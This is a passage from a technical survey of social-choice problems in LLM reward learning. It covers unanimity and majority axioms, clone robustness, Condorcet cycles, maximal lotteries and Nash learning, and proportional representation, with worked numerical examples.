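| 768 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

With 500 features or fewer, the Bradley–Terry reward reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the slack method, which was designed to protect them. A likely reason is that the Bradley–Terry loss gives a 5–0 vote more influence than a 3–2 vote, while the slack method treats them the same.

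The result with 768 features may partly reflect memorisation. Ranking four statements in each of 500 groups imposes at most 1,500 requirements on neighbouring pairs, and 768 adjustable weights can satisfy many of them by coincidence. A test on held-out statements would show whether this happened, but Nasipuri and colleagues report none. Their Bradley–Terry fit may also have been weaker than usual, because they limited its weights to between −1 and 1 and its optimiser to 100 iterations.

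### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the linear reward and the ordinary loss, and change the data. In a linear model, the direction of the difference between two responses' feature vectors determines who prefers which response, and the length of that difference affects the comparison's influence on the fit.

In an idealised setting, every annotator judges comparisons that cover all directions equally, and the difference between the two options' feature vectors always has length 1. If at least two annotators' weight vectors point in different directions, the fitted reward provably respects every unanimous preference, even for pairs that nobody compared. The result holds for the logistic loss and many other convex losses.

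The proof relies on the data being distributed the same way in every direction, so the loss for one annotator depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that annotator's weight vector. For a fixed length, a smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose all annotators prefer a difference x, but θ gives it a negative score. Turning θ towards x by a suitable amount, without changing its length, reduces its angle to every annotator's vector. This lowers every annotator's loss, so the original θ cannot have minimised the loss.

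For the logistic loss, the same symmetry implies that θ points exactly along the average of the annotators' weight vectors, after each vector is scaled to length 1. In the six-response example, two thirds of annotators have weights (1, 3) and one third have (−1, 0), so the average is about (−0.12, 0.63). This ranks c' above c, as every annotator does, but it also ranks b above a, while the larger group ranks a above b. Unanimity therefore holds again, but pairwise majority consistency still fails. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that such failures occur for every strictly convex loss their theorem covers.

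They question whether majority consistency is desirable in this setting. If annotators hold only two weight vectors, the axiom requires the reward to switch completely from one to the other when the first one's share falls from 51% to 49%. An average changes gradually, which may suit a constitution of weighted principles better.

Covering all directions equally is not enough if the lengths of the differences vary with direction. In Hollender and Kraiczy's counterexample, the differences lie on an ellipse and are slightly longer vertically than horizontally. Even a small vertical weight produces large reward gaps on the longer comparisons, so the fit tilts slightly towards the horizontal. The two annotators have almost opposite preferences, and this small tilt reverses some of the few preferences they share. If lengths vary randomly but have the same distribution in every direction, the guarantee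 still holds.

Developers can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before calculating the loss, but this doesn't always help. Applying an invertible linear map to all the features leaves the available linear rewards unchanged, so the fit ranks the responses as before. The guarantee therefore also holds for any data that such a map would make symmetrical, such as differences that form an elliptical, bell-shaped cloud. Rescaling those differences to equal lengths would leave their directions uneven and could remove the guarantee.

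Uniform directions are harder to arrange, because annotators can compare only responses that a person or model has written. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest using principal component analysis to find directions that are rare in the data, then giving comparisons along those directions more weight or collecting more of them. They don't calculate how many comparisons this would take and report no experiments.

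### What developers would need

| Method | Guarantee with linear rewards | What it requires | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-based loss | Pairwise majority consistency | The majority verdict on each pair, and no limit on the size of the weights | None by Ge and colleagues |
| Leximax Copeland | Unanimity, pairwise majority consistency, majority consistency and winner monotonicity | Majority verdicts, a reliable list of unanimous pairs, and annotators who rank linearly | None by Ge and colleagues |
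| Slack | Both main axioms for compared responses with slack, neither for the linear part alone | The majority verdict on each pair | Artificial rankings and group deliberation data, with fixed features |
| Uniform comparisons | Unanimity for all pairs, including new ones | Control over the directions and lengths of comparisons, and annotators who rank linearly | None by Hollender and Kraiczy |
| Soft Kemeny | Pairwise majority consistency as τ approaches zero | Ordinary comparisons, and training that finds the minimum | Artificial preferences among up to nine alternatives |

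Only the uniform-data method gives any guarantee about responses that annotators haven't seen, and it requires the strongest assumptions about the data. The majority-based loss is closest to current practice, since many projects already reduce their labels to majority verdicts, as Halpern and colleagues report.

The researchers who proposed these methods did not train language models with them. They tested only the slack method on real human rankings, and they measured how its reward ordered existing statements, not what a model trained on that reward would write. A direct test would train two models on the same comparisons, one with a repair and one without, and then use held-out prompts to count how often each model favours the response that every annotator rejected. MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, could supply the comparisons.

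## Near-duplicate responses

The methods so far take the set of responses as given. But under standard reward learning, adding a reworded copy of one response can change which response wins, even if nobody's opinion changes.

Suppose 55% of annotators prefer response a to response b, and 45% prefer b to a. The developers then add b', a copy of b with one clumsy sentence. Everyone ranks it directly below b, so 55% now rank a ≻ b ≻ b' and 45% rank b ≻ b' ≻ a.

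| Response | Borda points before | Borda points after |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| b | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| b' | – | 0.45 |

Since the fitted rewards follow the Borda points, b now wins, because it earns a full point from every annotator for beating its own copy. Before the copy was added, the fitted Bradley–Terry model correctly predicted that 55% of annotators prefer a to b. Now it predicts 37%. Someone who wanted b to win could exploit this by adding more copies. With nine such copies, b would win even if 90% of annotators preferred a.

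This example works only if annotators reliably notice that b' is worse than b. If a share q of them prefer b to b', then b has 0.45 + q points against 1.10 for a, so b overtakes a only when q is above 0.65. If annotators chose between b and b' at random, b would have 0.95 points and a would stay ahead.

### Clones in elections and in generated text

In voting theory, two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. The economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced the axiom of independence of clones in 1987. As Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, states it, removing one of two clones must have these effects:

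- Each candidate outside the pair wins if and only if it won before.
- The remaining clone wins if and only if at least one of the pair won before.

Borda violates the axiom in the 55/45 example, because removing b' makes a win instead of b. Counting first places also violates it, but there copies reduce each other's chances of winning by splitting their supporters. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, satisfies the axiom. In the example it eliminates b' first, and a then beats b.

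Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's responses to a prompt often cluster around a few answers, each appearing in many versions that differ in wording, order or length. The number of versions depends partly on how developers sample and filter the responses, so it is a poor guide to what annotators want.

Delemazure looked for clones in the same kind of group deliberation data that Nasipuri and colleagues used, with five people and four statements in each group. At least one pair of clones appeared in 36.5% of the 2,581 groups, compared with 17.3% of simulated groups with random rankings. The statements in those pairs may still differ in meaning, because every pair of neighbours counts as clones if all five people give the same ranking.

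In 9% of cases, removing one of two clones changed the Borda result in a way the axiom forbids. This never happened under instant-runoff voting. When one of the five people ranked another statement between the clones, the figures rose to 29% for Borda and 15% for instant-runoff voting.

### Robustness to approximate clones

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define copies by their content instead of their rankings. Each response is a point in a space S, such as the space of text embeddings, and similar responses are close together. A reward-learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of responses and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. Whenever developers add a response y' within ε of an existing response y, the rewards before and after satisfy

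$$|r_{\text{after}}(y) - r_{\text{after}}(y')| \le \delta$$

$$|r_{\text{after}}(z) - r_{\text{before}}(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every original response } z$$

The first condition requires the copy and the original to have nearly equal rewards. The second requires all existing rewards to stay nearly the same, whereas Tideman's axiom protects only the winner. The definition assumes that the data match the population's preference shares exactly. In a small sample, comparisons with a copy would provide new information, so the rewards should be allowed to change.

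Standard reward learning fails this test even when the copy is exact. In Procaccia and colleagues' proof, 40% of annotators rank a ≻ b ≻ c, 30% rank c ≻ a ≻ b and 30% rank b ≻ c ≻ a. Each annotator assigns rewards of 4.6, 2.3 and 0 to their first, second and third choices, and chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. The developers then add c', an exact copy of c.

| Response | Borda points before | Borda points after |
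|---|---|---|
| a | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| b | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| c | 0.91 | 1.41 |
| c' | – | 1.41 |

Annotators choose b over c 64% of the time, but a over c only 45% of the time. A second copy of c therefore helps b more than a, and b overtakes a. This requires at least one of their rewards to change by more than half the original gap between them. The copy is at distance zero from c, so no choice of ε can prevent this change.

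Developers can merge exact copies before training, but a copy with one word changed would have almost the same preference shares and could also reverse the order. Merging all responses within some fixed distance would leave the same problem for responses just beyond that distance.

Majority-vote labels solve the 55/45 example, because a beats both b and b', but they don't solve this one. Here the majorities form a cycle, so a, b and c start with equal Copeland scores, and adding c' puts b alone at the top.

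### Weighting responses by how distinct they are

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. Their weighted loss is

$$L_w(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

The weight w(y) is the fraction of the space S that is closer to y than to any other response in the data. In one of the paper's examples, S is a square with sides of length 1, and the developers add a response at (0.9, 1), close to the one at (1, 1).

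| Position of response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The two neighbours together have a weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 that (1, 1) had alone. This difference shrinks as the copy gets closer to the original.

The rewards that minimise the weighted loss satisfy, for every response y,

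$$\sum_z w(z)\,P(y \succ z) = \lambda\, r(y) + \sum_z w(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

where the sums include y itself, with P(y ≻ y) = 1/2. The left side is a weighted Borda score, and the rewards follow its order. If an exact copy and its original share the original's weight, both sums stay the same for every response. The old rewards therefore still solve the equations, and the copy gets the same reward as the original.

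An approximate copy also changes the preference shares slightly. If this raises any rewards, the response whose reward rises most has no smaller a lead over any other response than before, so the right side of its equation rises by at least λ times the increase in its reward. The left side can rise by no more than the shares do, so the increase in reward must be small. The same reasoning shows that any decreases are small and that small changes in the weights have small effects.

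Procaccia and colleagues prove this step differently, with a bound that depends on the smallest weight. They use the weights from before the copy was added, but the smallest weight can be close to zero afterwards, as it is for (1, 1). The argument above avoids this gap, so their theorem still holds.

The theorem assumes that preferences are smooth, meaning that for some constant K, every annotator's rewards for two responses differ by at most K times the distance between the responses. Annotators also choose with Bradley–Terry noise, so they split almost evenly between a response and a very close copy.

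The 55/45 example violates this assumption, because everyone prefers b to b'. If a has half the total weight and b and b' have a quarter each, the weighted Borda scores are 0.525 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.35 for b', so b still wins. With these weights, b wins whenever more than 70% of annotators prefer it to b', compared with 65% under the standard loss. Weighting corrects for the number of copies, but it does little when annotators consistently notice a small difference between the copies.

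Smoothness is plausible for many paraphrases, since *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people often reverse a slight preference when they judge the same pair again. It is less plausible when a tiny edit changes the meaning. Two medical answers that differ only in whether the dose is 5 mg or 50 mg may have very similar embeddings, but annotators who know the right dose would strongly prefer one of them.

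KL-regularised training can also magnify the changes that the tolerance δ allows. With β = 5 and δ = 0.1, adding a copy could change the odds between two responses by a factor of up to 2.7.

### A test with descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tested both losses on the prompt "Describe Paris", using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write the responses and to play the annotators. There were three types of annotator:

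| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

For each comparison in the first dataset, a randomly chosen annotator picked the better of two generated descriptions of Paris, on two topics drawn at random from romance, art and food. The second dataset added a fourth topic, "restaurants", which is nearly a copy of food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. Small neural networks were trained on the text embeddings, and the results were averaged over 20 runs.

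With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted loss, romance came first in both, and the average rewards changed little.

The annotators have the same three rankings as in the proof, in the same proportions. About 70% should prefer art to food but only 40% should prefer romance to food, so a second food topic helps art. The experiment confirms that the failure can occur with neural networks and with only one comparison per response, but it was set up to produce that failure. Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is, and that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" would probably not divide so sharply by topic.

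Their method for estimating the weights is also questionable. They drew 100,000 random points from a unit cube in up to 1,500 dimensions and counted how often each response was the nearest. OpenAI's embeddings have length 1, so no two responses can be more than 2 apart, but a typical point in a 1,500-dimensional unit cube is more than ten units from all of them. Which response is nearest may then depend more on where the cube lies than on how many similar responses there are. However, romance also stayed first when they drew the points from a region closer to the responses.

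### Deciding what counts as a copy

Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the embedding, the distance measure and the space S. Developers no longer have to find duplicates, but they still have to decide which responses are similar. An embedding might place a Christian reply to the grieving user close to a Muslim one because both offer prayers, although many annotators would strongly prefer one to the other. Treating them as near-copies would reduce their combined weight relative to the secular replies.

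Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that the weight formula can give very different weights to nearly identical items, as it does to (1, 1) and (0.9, 1). The difference in weights doesn't affect the rewards if annotators treat the copies alike. But in the 55/45 example, if a keeps half the total weight, b wins only when b' has more than a tenth of the total.

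Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose a formula that gives close neighbours similar weights. Every point in space divides one vote equally among the items within a radius r of it. However, even an almost exact copy can take weight from a third item up to 2r away, so using this formula in the weighted loss could break the second robustness condition. They prove that in three-dimensional space, no formula that treats symmetrically placed items alike can both keep the total weight of every cluster stable and give close neighbours similar weights.

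A more basic objection is that repetition can be informative. Procaccia and colleagues note that an "alternative" could be a question together with its answer, and that Anthropic let its crowdworkers choose what to ask about. If people ask for help with job applications a hundred times as often as they ask about beekeeping, mistakes about job applications affect far more users. Reducing the weight of similar questions would discard information about how often people ask them. It would be safer to count repeated prompts in full and correct only for copies among the responses to each prompt.

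How often a response occurs can matter even among responses to one prompt. If developers draw the responses from the model they are training, the standard loss compares each response with what the model currently writes. The weighted loss approximates comparing it with every point in S, counted equally. This is not a neutral standard either, because many of those points may not correspond to any text.

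### Copies and maximal lotteries

Maximal lotteries, which randomise using majority margins, are unaffected by exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues point out that an approximate copy can change the lottery, however close it is to the original. Suppose 50.1% of annotators prefer a to b, so the lottery always selects a. The developers then improve one word of b to make b', which 50.1% prefer to a and 50.1% prefer to b. The lottery now always selects b'. With the same data, standard reward learning would give all three responses rewards within 0.01 of each other.

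## Cyclic majorities and randomised policies

Suppose annotators form a Condorcet cycle in which two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. No reward function can reproduce these shares. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two responses must equal the log-odds of the preference share, log(P/(1 − P)). For a two-thirds majority that is log 2, so the rewards would have to satisfy

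$$[r(a)-r(b)] + [r(b)-r(c)] + [r(c)-r(a)] = 3\log 2 \approx 2.08$$

But each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left side is always 0.

Standard reward learning gives all three responses the same reward, because each has a Borda score of one. KL-regularised training on equal rewards leaves the language model unchanged, even though a clear majority prefers one response to the other in every pair.

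A weaker requirement than fitting the preference shares is that the reward rank y above y' whenever a majority prefers y. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no pair is tied, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. For example, if 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c and 60% prefer a to c, the log-odds around the loop add up to 0.41 instead of 0, so no Bradley–Terry reward fits the shares. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and c still agree with every majority.

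### How often majorities form cycles

Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They assume that annotators draw their rankings independently, either with all rankings equally likely or from the Luce model. In the Luce model, every response has a positive weight. An annotator picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then ranks the remaining responses in the same way. The theorem requires the weights to stay between two fixed positive bounds.

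A majority cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. When three annotators rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%. A set of 100 responses can be split into 33 separate triples, with one response left over. Each triple has an independent 5.6% chance of forming a cycle, so the probability that at least one does is 85%.

Adding annotators has a different effect, because the cycles in the theorem come from asking only a few people. The population as a whole has no cycle, since the Luce model is the same as the Bradley–Terry model for any two responses. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the chance of a cycle falls from 2.5% with three annotators to less than 0.1% with 101. When all rankings are equally likely, adding annotators doesn't remove the cycles, but only because the population is evenly split on every pair. With three responses, the chance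 of a cycle then rises from 5.6% with three annotators to a limit of about 8.8%.

The theorem is therefore weak evidence that populations have preferences no reward can represent. Liu, Long and colleagues also calculate how often cycles occur in whole populations. If every division of a large population among the six rankings of three responses is equally likely, about 6% of the divisions produce a cycle. This figure also depends on an assumed distribution of preferences rather than a measured one.

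In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) measured how often cycles occur in real rankings. Their dataset contains professional designers' rankings of AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each. For comparison, they repeatedly drew four items and five people from three older datasets.

| Rankings of four items by five people | Share with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
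| AI-generated images, four strongest models | 6.0% |
| Graphic designs, depending on the criterion | 6.2% to 15.0% |
| Types of sushi | 10.7% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Random rankings | 21.1% |

Cycles are less common than they would be by chance, but they are not rare. With panels of five, some cycles will be due to sampling noise, so the populations the panels were drawn from probably have fewer.

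The low rates do not rule out factions with incompatible tastes among the designers, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that they do. A cycle needs at least three different rankings. If five people belong to two camps, each with its own ranking, the larger camp wins every pairwise vote and no cycle can occur.

None of these datasets contains people's judgments of chatbot text. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, found majority cycles in some of their 3,600 sets of comparisons between AI systems, but the judges were language models. The test data in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) contain cycles of chatbot responses, but the researchers built them by switching criteria between pairs, such as from honesty to helpfulness. The results show that a model can learn a cycle, but they don't measure how often annotators produce one.

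### Richer features expose more cycles

A reward model can only encounter a cycle among responses that its features distinguish. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the loss of a reward model accordingly. Let p be the true preference share for a pair of responses, and let p̃ be the average share over all pairs that look the same to the embedding. The amount by which the loss exceeds the lowest possible loss is exactly

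$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

where Δr is the reward gap. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from forcing the remaining shares into a single reward.

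In the two-thirds cycle, suppose the embedding does not distinguish a from c. Two thirds prefer a to b but only one third prefer c to b, so the average share preferring them to b is one half. Equal rewards fit this average perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero. The embedding loss is 0.057 for each comparison of two different responses. If a richer embedding separates a from c, the embedding loss falls to zero, but the best rewards are still equal, so the agreement cost rises to 0.057 and the total stays the same.

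Dong and colleagues prove that the embedding loss is at least twice the mean squared difference between p and p̃, which cannot rise as the embedding gets richer. They also derive a lower bound on the agreement cost that grows with the share of triples forming clear cycles. This bound covers only rewards whose predictions are no more lopsided than the shares p̃. Ordinary fitted rewards can break this condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild. In the 60/40 profile, where 60% rank a ≻ b ≻ c and 40% rank b ≻ c ≻ a, the fitted model predicts that 78% prefer a to c, but the true share is 60%.

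The tradeoff was tested on artificial data and three real datasets: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). The experiments represented each item with a pretrained sentence encoder, varied the number of dimensions, and fitted one reward to each group of items that the embedding could not distinguish. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

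Cycles alone cannot explain that last finding. The theory assumes that the richer embedding keeps every distinction the coarser one made. If it does, any reward available with the coarser embedding is also available with the richer one, so the lowest achievable loss on the same data cannot rise. Either the fitting procedure stopped short of the minimum, or the richer embedding dropped some of those distinctions. The result is therefore not a good reason to choose poorer features. The decomposition is more useful as a diagnosis, because a high agreement cost means that better features won't help and the developers need something other than a single reward.

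### Maximal lotteries

One alternative is to choose a probability for each response. Let m(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y) be the majority margin of y over z. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution p over the responses such that

$$\sum_y p(y)\,m(y,z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every response } z$$

A response drawn from p at least breaks even, on average, against any fixed response, and therefore against any distribution over responses. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists, and there is almost always only one.

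Suppose 55% of annotators prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 65% prefer c to a. The margins are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, so the three conditions are

$$-0.10\,p(b) + 0.30\,p(c) \ge 0$$
$$0.10\,p(a) - 0.20\,p(c) \ge 0$$
$$-0.30\,p(a) + 0.20\,p(b) \ge 0$$

The first requires p(b) to be at most 3p(c), the second requires p(a) to be at least 2p(c), and the third requires p(b) to be at least 1.5p(a), and so at least 3p(c). All three must therefore be equalities, and the probabilities are 1/3 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/6 for c.

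| Response | Beats | Loses to | Borda points | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, 55–45 | c, 35–65 | 0.90 | 1/3 |
| b | c, 60–40 | a, 45–55 | 1.05 | 1/2 |
| c | a, 65–35 | b, 40–60 | 1.05 | 1/6 |

Standard reward learning would rank b and c equal and put a last, but the lottery gives a twice the probability of c. The only role of c is to keep the lottery from losing to a, and a small probability is enough for this because c beats a by three times the margin by which a beats b.

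The lottery always selects the Condorcet winner if there is one. It also respects unanimity, so if everyone prefers y to y', it never selects y'. This is because y does at least as well as y' against any third response and beats y' itself, so a lottery that sometimes selected y' would lose to y on average.

In 2016, Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved that, given some basic conditions such as continuity, maximal lotteries are the only rule with these two properties:

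- Population-consistency: if two separate groups both accept a lottery, so does the combined group.
- Composition-consistency: if annotators all rank a set of near-copies next to one another, the set gets the same total probability as a single response in its place, and the lottery among the copies alone determines how they share it.

The first property is easy to verify, because the margins of two groups add when the groups are pooled. The second protects against the copying problem that affects Borda, provided everyone ranks the copies next to each other. No deterministic rule can have both properties.

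Young's theorem, which singles out Borda, relies on a similar consistency condition that conflicts with always choosing a Condorcet winner. In the earlier example, a group of three had a as its Condorcet winner, and a group of six was symmetrical between a, b and c. Borda ties all three responses for the group of six, so a must win when the groups combine. A maximal lottery gives each response a one-third chance for the group of six, which differs from the lottery for the group of three. Population-consistency therefore doesn't constrain the combined group's choice, and the nine annotators can choose b, their Condorcet winner.

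*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* also credits the rule with independence of irrelevant alternatives "in a probabilistic sense". The qualification matters because removing a response with positive probability can reverse the order of the others. In the 55/60/65 example, b is more likely than a, but if c were not available, a would win every time, even though nobody's view of a and b has changed. Removing a response with zero probability leaves the lottery unchanged.

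### Nash learning and self-play

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a training method in 2023 that leads to the same lotteries. Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the share of annotators who prefer the first. Such a model can represent a cycle, because it doesn't have to give each response a single number. Training then looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

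$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here P(π ≻ π') is the probability that a random annotator prefers a response from π to a response from π'. A preference share is one half plus half the margin, so a policy that solves this problem is a maximal lottery. *Jackpot!* proves this when ties count as half a vote, and shows that it still holds if indifferent annotators pick a response at random.

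In practice, both policies are also trained with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the 60/40 profile, with starting probabilities of 50% for a and 25% each for b and c, the Nash policy at β = 5 gives 64% to a, 25% to b and 10% to c. Standard training at the same β gave only 30% to a and 70% to b. The two methods move a in opposite directions, though the sizes of the shifts are not comparable because rewards and preference shares are on different scales. As β grows, the Nash policy approaches always answering with a, the Condorcet winner.

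Self-play methods reach the same solution without training a separate opponent. In Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), the model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is the share of the others it beats. This is a Borda score with competitors drawn from the current model, whereas standard reward learning fixes the competitors when the data are collected. If the model starts to favour b, responses that beat b therefore get higher rewards.

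*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) makes this connection precise for one natural training procedure. The procedure's first step is the same as ordinary RLHF in which each response's reward is its average advantage over the starting model's responses. Cycles affect the result only from the second step on.

*Jackpot!* compared SPO with standard RLHF on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The prompt asked for a favourite colour, and the answer could be red, blue or green. Each test used 2,048 comparisons generated from an artificial population.

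| Population | Standard RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% blue ≻ red ≻ green, 40% red ≻ green ≻ blue | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| 60% blue ≻ red, 40% red ≻ blue | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| One third each: red ≻ blue ≻ green, green ≻ red ≻ blue, blue ≻ green ≻ red | Always green | About a third each |

In the cycle, the three colours have equal Borda scores, so an ideal reward model would have left the starting probabilities unchanged. Chance differences in the data or the training gave green a slightly higher reward, and training then raised green's probability to 1. The experiment confirms that the theory holds for a neural network, but choosing among three one-word answers to one prompt is much simpler than ordinary chatbot use. In particular, a real preference model has to predict the majority on pairs of texts that nobody has compared.

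Koriyama and Liang object that a chatbot has no opponent, so preparing for the worst possible one may be too pessimistic a goal. Halpern and colleagues, however, report that this caution gives an optimal guarantee on average welfare. Koriyama and Liang instead propose a random walk that repeatedly replaces the current response with another, favouring replacements that annotators prefer to the current one. With a uniform starting model and log-odds as the measure of preference, the walk on the 55/60/65 cycle settles at 29% for a, 36% for b and 35% for c. It spreads probability more evenly than the maximal lottery, but it would also keep some probability on responses that lose to a Condorcet winner.

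### Which payoffs keep the guarantees

This game can use payoffs other than the preference share. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace P(y ≻ y') with Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) for a general function Ψ and ask which functions keep the good properties. They assume that no two responses are tied.

The game always selects a Condorcet winner when there is one if and only if

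$$\Psi(t) \ge \Psi(\tfrac12) \ \text{ for } t \ge \tfrac12, \qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \ \text{ for } t < \tfrac12$$

So Ψ doesn't even have to be increasing. It only has to place majorities and minorities on the correct sides of an even split.

When there is no Condorcet winner, a natural substitute is the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group. In the 55/60/65 example it contains all three responses. If annotators also compared a fourth response that lost to each of them, the Smith set would leave it out. A method is Smith consistent if it only ever uses responses from this set. For a continuous Ψ, this holds exactly when the second half of the condition above holds and the payoffs are also symmetrical:

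$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\,\Psi(\tfrac12)$$

Both the share and its log-odds satisfy this. With log-odds as the payoff, the lottery in the example becomes 33.1% for a, 50.5% for b and 16.4% for c, almost the same as before. A payoff that depends only on which side has the majority isn't continuous, but it would give each response exactly one third. The choice of payoff therefore affects the probabilities more than it affects which responses can appear.

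Shi and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, since a preference model with inaccurate percentages still finds the Condorcet winner if it gets every majority right. But that is difficult when votes are close, because an error of one percentage point can reverse a 50.5% majority. The lottery may then move all its probability to another response.

Shi and colleagues also prove a negative result about preference matching, which asks the policy to reproduce the division of opinion. If 60% of annotators prefer y and 40% prefer y', a matching policy would write y 60% of the time. A method that always selects a Condorcet winner can't do this, because it writes y every time. Giving up that property doesn't help, since no smooth payoff that developers could learn from pairwise preferences guarantees a single equilibrium equal to the matching policy, even if the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry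 model perfectly. When they do fit, the older method, standard KL-regularised training, produces the matching policy if β = 1 and the starting model is uniform, because it gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), but real starting models are far from uniform.

### Objections to the lottery

Users may not want an answer that depends on chance. Language models already sample their words at random, but much of that variation affects only the wording, whereas a lottery could give one grieving user a religious reply and the next a secular one. A lottery would be hard to defend on a factual question, where a cycle among annotators means that some of them are wrong and the developers should find out who is right.

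The case for the lottery is stronger where people want different things. In the two-thirds cycle, whichever response the developers fix, two thirds of annotators prefer one particular alternative. No alternative has such a majority against an even lottery. But developers who want a single answer also have reasonable options, such as Kemeny's rule, which looks for the ranking with the fewest disagreements. It breaks the 55/60/65 cycle at its narrowest majority and returns b ≻ c ≻ a. Finding that ranking can be slow when there are many responses, although *Close and Sort* gives a fast exact method for a weighted version of the rule when the log-odds have a simple two-dimensional structure.

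The lottery also randomises less often than one might expect from this debate. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties, it mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. There can be a winner even when some responses form a cycle, because a response outside the cycle may beat all the others. Every case without a winner does contain a cycle, so such cases made up at most 15% of the human data above.

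The claim that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences needs qualifying. If 55% prefer a and 45% prefer b, the lottery always selects a, because the method doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size. It produces variety when majority preferences form a cycle, but this doesn't protect minorities.

A more technical objection is that maximal lotteries violate monotonicity, so a response can become less likely because annotators like it more. In a three-way cycle, the probability of each response is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose 5% of annotators in the example switch from ranking b directly above a to ranking a directly above b. This widens a's margin over b, so c becomes more likely and a becomes less likely.

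| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share preferring a to b | 55% | 60% |
| Probability of a | 33% | 29% |
| Probability of b | 50% | 43% |
| Probability of c | 17% | 29% |

Nobody has changed their mind about c, and a has gained support, but c's probability in the lottery rises to offset a's larger margin over b. Borda never responds to added support in this way.

The failure occurs only when the lottery randomises. A Condorcet winner that gains support remains the winner, and a response with zero probability cannot become less likely. The failure could still matter if developers collect feedback in rounds. Annotators who saw response a improve and voted for it more often would find the next version of the model using it less, and the developers could not explain this by pointing to anyone who preferred the other answers.

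## Representing groups in proportion to their size

Suppose 51% of annotators prefer response a to response b, and 49% prefer b to a. Standard reward learning gives a the higher reward, and without a KL penalty the trained model then always writes a. Nash learning gives the same result, because a is the Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues object that nearly half the annotators never get the response they prefer, and that the outcome is fragile, since the model would switch to always writing b if 2% of annotators changed sides.

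The KL penalty weakens both effects. The fitted reward gap is only 0.04, so a model that initially writes each response half the time would write response *a* 55% of the time at β = 5 and 88% of the time at β = 50.

### Is a proportional model fairer?

As with maximal lotteries, the case for proportionality is strongest when people want different things and nobody is mistaken. If 51% of grieving users want a secular reply and 49% want a religious one, a two-point lead is a poor reason to write only secular replies. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a wider form of this problem, "preference collapse", in which training amplifies majority views and makes a model's answers less varied.

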